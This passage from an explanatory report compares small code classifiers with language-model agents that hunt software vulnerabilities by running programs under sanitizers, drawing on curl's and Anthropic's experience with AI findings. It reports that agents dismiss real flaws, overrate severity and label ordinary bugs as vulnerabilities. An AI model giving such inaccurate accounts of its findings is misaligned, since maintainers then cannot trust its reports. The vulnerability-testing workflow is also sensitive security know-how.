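PatchCon is a contrastive method built on CodeBERT. It pushes the vector of a vulnerable function away from those of safe functions, giving double weight to the function's own repaired version, and processes long functions in several chunks. It got 32.6% of the pairs right and 12.0% the wrong way round, a difference of 20.6 points, compared with a difference of 3.5 points for CodeBERT. When trained without the vulnerable–repaired pairs, it got only 7.2% right. The improvement therefore came largely from how the model used the Linux data. Some of it may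 also come from overlap, since the random split could put functions from the same CVE in both the training and test sets.

Most projects have far fewer labels than Linux. Devign's retraining used about 1,300 vulnerable functions, but DiverseVul has an average of only about five fixing commits per project outside the ten projects with the most fixes. Labelling functions at random is a slow way to get more. If 3.6% of functions are vulnerable, 200 chosen at random would include about seven vulnerable ones and take an expert 100 hours to label, at half an hour each. Past security fixes are a quicker source, but they over-represent the kinds of flaw that people already know how to find.

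A few labels from the new project might still be enough to adapt a model trained on other projects. A fair test compares a model trained on the other projects plus these labels with one trained on these labels alone. *Cross-Project Bug Localization* (2026) sets up this comparison for a related task, finding the code responsible for a reported bug, with about 20% of the new project's bugs as the labels. It cites earlier research on predicting software defects in which the benefit of data from other projects varied from case to case, and no single property of the projects reliably predicted it.

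A team may therefore have to run the comparison on its own code. If it has 50 past vulnerabilities, it can adapt the model with the older 25 and test it on the newer 25. With so few test cases, a measured recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The team could still identify a detector that finds almost nothing, but it couldn't reliably choose between two similar ones.

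## Language-model agents that test suspected flaws by running the program

A project with few recorded vulnerabilities can't supply many labels, but its developers can usually run its code. A language-model agent can run it too, because it is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read files, run commands and choose its next step from the results. The agent can look for an input that makes the whole program fail, whereas a trained classifier outputs a score for one function.

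### From a score to an observed failure

The function `get_value` checks an index against the end of an array but not against zero. A classifier gives it the same score whatever its callers do. An agent can search the repository for the callers and trace where the index comes from. If one caller passes on a number from a file without checking it, the agent can hypothesize that a negative number in the file makes the program read memory in front of the array. The agent then builds the program with a sanitizer, runs it on such a file, and keeps the finding only if the sanitizer reports the bad read. If an earlier check rejects the file, the sanitizer reports no bad read, and the agent revises or drops the hypothesis.

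Zhang and Chen, whose agents audited dataset labels in this way, check after every run whether the program entered the suspected function, whether it executed the disputed operation, and whether a detection tool reported a violation. If the program never reached the function, the agent changes the input or the entry point. If it reached the function but not the operation, the agent changes the conditions. If the operation ran without a report, the detection tool may be the wrong one.

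OpenSSF (2026), an industry foundation for open-source security, advises developers to use separate steps to look for possible flaws and to confirm them. An agent that does both at once often finds reasons to dismiss real vulnerabilities.

Agents that test suspected flaws by running the program need no labelled examples from the project, because the program's behaviour shows whether a flaw is real. Running the program also supplies the context that function-level models lack, including callers, macros and global variables. The language model may have seen old CVE reports in pretraining, but remembering a report can't explain how it finds a flaw that nobody had reported.

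### What agents have found

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested autonomous systems on artificial flaws in its 2025 AI Cyber Challenge. According to Zhang and Chen, the systems found 54 flaws and patched 43 across 54 million lines of code. Artificial flaws make scoring easy because the organisers know the answers, but these flaws may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes developers make.

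Agents soon produced results on real software. *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (Stubbings, 2026) describes using GitHub's open-source agent on Android software. In *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that Microsoft's system, MDASH, uses teams of agents to find flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them. When GitHub and Microsoft tried it on six open-source projects, thousands of raw findings yielded 99 checked, private reports, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

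According to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), a Microsoft model did the first scan, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers verified the rest by hand and worked out fixes. The manual checks took about two days per project. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes were in released versions.

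If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most 5% of the raw findings became reports. Some of the rest were duplicates rather than false findings, but the raw output was far from ready to send.

The largest published counts come from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source software. Six outside security firms check some of the findings. The November figures below are from Anthropic (2026), and the May figures are from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

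| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by the firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

The firms reviewed more than three times as many findings in November as in May, but the number they hadn't reviewed rose from 21,119 to 31,590. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the firms' review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. It warns that these reports may include false positives.

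The 94.2% applies only to the findings that the firms reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, so the share could differ among the rest. The 94.2% also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code isn't normally reachable.

### What a failed search leaves open

An agent that finds nothing has tried only some inputs. How much this should reassure a developer depends on how good the search was. Let p be the probability that the program has a flaw of a certain kind before the search, and s the probability that the search would find such a flaw if there were one. After a search that finds nothing,

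P(flaw | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If p is 10%, a failed search lowers the probability of a flaw to 2.2% when the search method finds 80% of such flaws. If the method finds only 20% of them, the probability falls only to 8.2%, so the developer learns little. But s is hard to measure for a new program, because that requires a list of the flaws it contains.

Repeating a search can find more flaws. Three independent searches that each find half of the flaws would together find 87.5%. But runs of the same model are not independent, and a model that overlooks a kind of flaw once will probably overlook it again. OpenSSF recommends using several different approaches and continuing until repeated runs stop finding anything useful.

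The history of curl shows how long it can take to find flaws in a program. curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet. It has billions of installations, and people and tools scan its code every day. *A curl audit by Aisle*, by curl's lead developer Stenberg (2026), reports that the security company Aisle still found flaws with AI tools that led to 35 published CVEs in about a year, more than any other group or person had found in curl. Anthropic then found a flaw that curl's maintainers rated HIGH, the second-highest of their four severity levels. They had published only two others at that level since 2021.

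### Failures that nobody sees

Running the program exposes a flaw only if something detects the damage. The flaw in the zstd compression library, described earlier, writes one byte past the end of a buffer. Zhang and Chen note that without a sanitizer, the program doesn't crash or report an error, because the byte lands in whatever memory comes next. An agent that relied on crashes to find flaws would have recorded the run as successful.

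Sanitizers detect many memory errors, and a time limit can reveal a program that hangs. A missing permission check is harder to detect because the program runs without error and returns a normal answer to the wrong person. To recognise this as a failure, the agent needs a rule about who may see what, and often that rule is found only in the documentation or known only to the developers. An agent can infer a rule from similar functions that do check permissions, but the finding then depends on that inference being correct.

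Agents do find flaws of this kind. Anthropic's public list of CVEs includes login bypasses, forged certificates and database injection. But about two-thirds of the roughly 95 entries are out-of-bounds reads or writes or use-after-free errors, the types that sanitizers detect best. This large share may also reflect which projects Anthropic scanned, many of which are written in C or C++, where such errors are common.

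### Getting the program to run

An agent needs a program that runs, whereas a classifier needs only the text of a function. Someone has to find the right compiler and libraries, then write a small program that feeds test inputs to the suspected code. Writing one such program usually takes several hours and knowledge of the project, according to documentation that Zhang and Chen cite from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Even with such programs, fuzzing runs only about 30% of the code in many OSS-Fuzz projects.

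Agents can do much of this work. In the label audit, they got a usable measurement for all but 539 of 35,849 functions, even though many of the functions came from old versions with outdated dependencies. The failures came from lost source code, missing dependencies, unusual platforms and outdated tools. Kernel code sometimes needed a virtual machine, and other code sometimes needed a particular device.

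However, a usable measurement is often not enough to decide whether a function is vulnerable, and the agents left another 7,981 functions undecided. They sometimes tested a function outside its project. Such a test can show that the function fails under certain conditions, but the rest of the program is needed to show that an attacker can create them.

### A real bug may not be a vulnerability

A reproducible failure still leaves a person to decide whether it matters for security. Curl's experience with OSS Scanner is the clearest example. Anthropic offers this service free to open-source projects and sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes, as Gooding (2026) explains in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. On November 5, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one message, each with material for reproducing the problem. Stenberg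 (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Most of the gap between the 11% and the 94% that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed comes from differences in what was counted. The firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if the project is unlikely to fix it. By a similar standard, 41 of curl's 45 findings were valid, or 91%. The label audits also disagreed about what to count.

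Curl's maintainers have also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes reports that depend on combinations of options nobody is likely to use. Others involve a malfunction that would occur every time, so any developer whose program triggered it would notice at once. An agent can reproduce these failures, but treating them as vulnerabilities protects no users.

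*High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg's account of the spring, puts the confirmed share of all reports to curl at 15–16%. The scanner's five out of 45 is compatible with a true rate of 5% to 24%, so the scanner may have been no worse on this measure. Ordinary bugs made up about 43% of reports on average earlier in the year, far below the scanner's 80%. Stenberg concludes that the scanner's reports are of high quality but call bugs vulnerabilities far too often.

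Other reviews of curl had similar results. A security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues. The maintainers were treating one as a confirmed vulnerability as of Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of June 12, 2026.

Agents overrate severity as well. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* covers 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Reviewers found that 1,587 were real, but agreed with the rating for only 1,094. Almost a third of the real flaws were less serious than Claude had rated them. Human reporters also misjudge whether a bug is a vulnerability, as Stenberg (2026) notes in *ignore the slop*.

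Proposed patches need the same scrutiny. The one completely wrong finding at curl had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix. A few of the other patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix.

### What each report costs a maintainer

In 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week. According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), assessing one took from hours to several days and usually involved several people. In the October 2026 slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg still estimates hours to days per issue. Better reports take longer to assess, because a maintainer can dismiss an invented bug quickly but has to understand a real one. Repairing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

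The rest of the work includes finding out when the bug entered the code, writing a public advisory and corresponding with the reporter. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* (2026) that this takes up almost all his working days.

By spring 2026, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and for several days in October about ten arrived each day, as Stenberg recounts in the *Daniel's week* email of October 24, 2026. A month later, the number had dropped to eight a week, and the maintainers confirmed none of those eight as a vulnerability, according to the email of November 21.

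Duplicate reports add to the load because several people run the same tools on the same code, find the same flaw and each send a long, detailed report that somebody must read before recognising it as a duplicate. curl's maintainers took no vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg expected an unusually high share of duplicates once they reopened (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, 2026). Since late October, the maintainers have asked people to file all but the most serious reports in public so that more volunteers can help assess them.

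The effort does produce repairs. In his email of September 18, 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl had published 45 CVEs so far that year. The October release added 24 more. In his email of December 5, he counted another 19 awaiting publication, which would bring the year's total to 88. That same week, OSS Scanner sent another 25 findings, all rated LOW, and the maintainers postponed them until after the next release.

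Other projects have less practice. According to 商傳媒, an ImageMagick maintainer in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At 30 minutes each, reading the 31,590 Anthropic findings that have had no outside review would take one person almost nine years of full-time work, not counting time to fix anything.

### Is there still a use for small classifiers?

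One reason to use classifiers is that they are cheaper to run than agents. In the label audit, an agent took about 20 minutes and $1.67 per function. At that rate, checking a project with 100,000 functions would cost $167,000 and take one agent almost four years, or 100 agents about two weeks. A small classifier can rescore every function after each change, on the company's own computers. A team could therefore use a classifier to rank the functions and send only the top of the list to an agent. The agent would also reduce the work caused by false alarms, since checking a wrong guess takes a test run instead of half an hour of an expert's time.

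The measured error rates allow a rough estimate of how well this would work. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, CodeBERT flagged 10.8% of the vulnerable functions and 2.65% of the others on projects it hadn't seen. Suppose a new project has 100,000 functions, of which 1,000 are vulnerable. At those rates, CodeBERT would flag 108 vulnerable functions and 2,624 others, and an agent could check all 2,732 for about $4,600, at $1.67 each. The same number of randomly chosen functions would include only about 27 vulnerable ones, a quarter as many. But the agent would never check the other 892 vulnerable functions. The actual cost would probably be higher, because the $1.67 figure comes from cases with a fixing commit.

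Without a classifier, an agent can still read the repository and decide which parts to test, rather than choosing at random. The strongest model in Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment gained almost nothing from a detailed prompt and a map of the code. A system of debating agents that ran no code also did far better than fine-tuned classifiers on PrimeVul's pairs.

Scanning can also cost far less than $1.67 per function. Stenberg quotes figures from Contrast Security for an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 in model fees and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take about 1,800 hours and cost $128,000. Contrast Security sells security products and has an interest in making unfiltered scans look expensive, but maintainers report similar review times. If these figures are typical, a classifier that made the scan free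 would save about 0.25% of the total cost. Reducing the number of findings that people have to review would save much more, but existing classifiers are poor at that because so many of their alarms are false.

That leaves classifiers with a narrower role, where an agent is too slow or nobody can build the program. A company may also be unwilling to send its code to an outside model provider, although it could run an open-weight model itself. Simpler tools are also an alternative to classifiers for quick checks on every change. OpenSSF advises developers to turn each fixed vulnerability into a regression test, a static-analysis rule or a fuzzing program. These run automatically, need no training data, and point to a specific mistake the project has made before.
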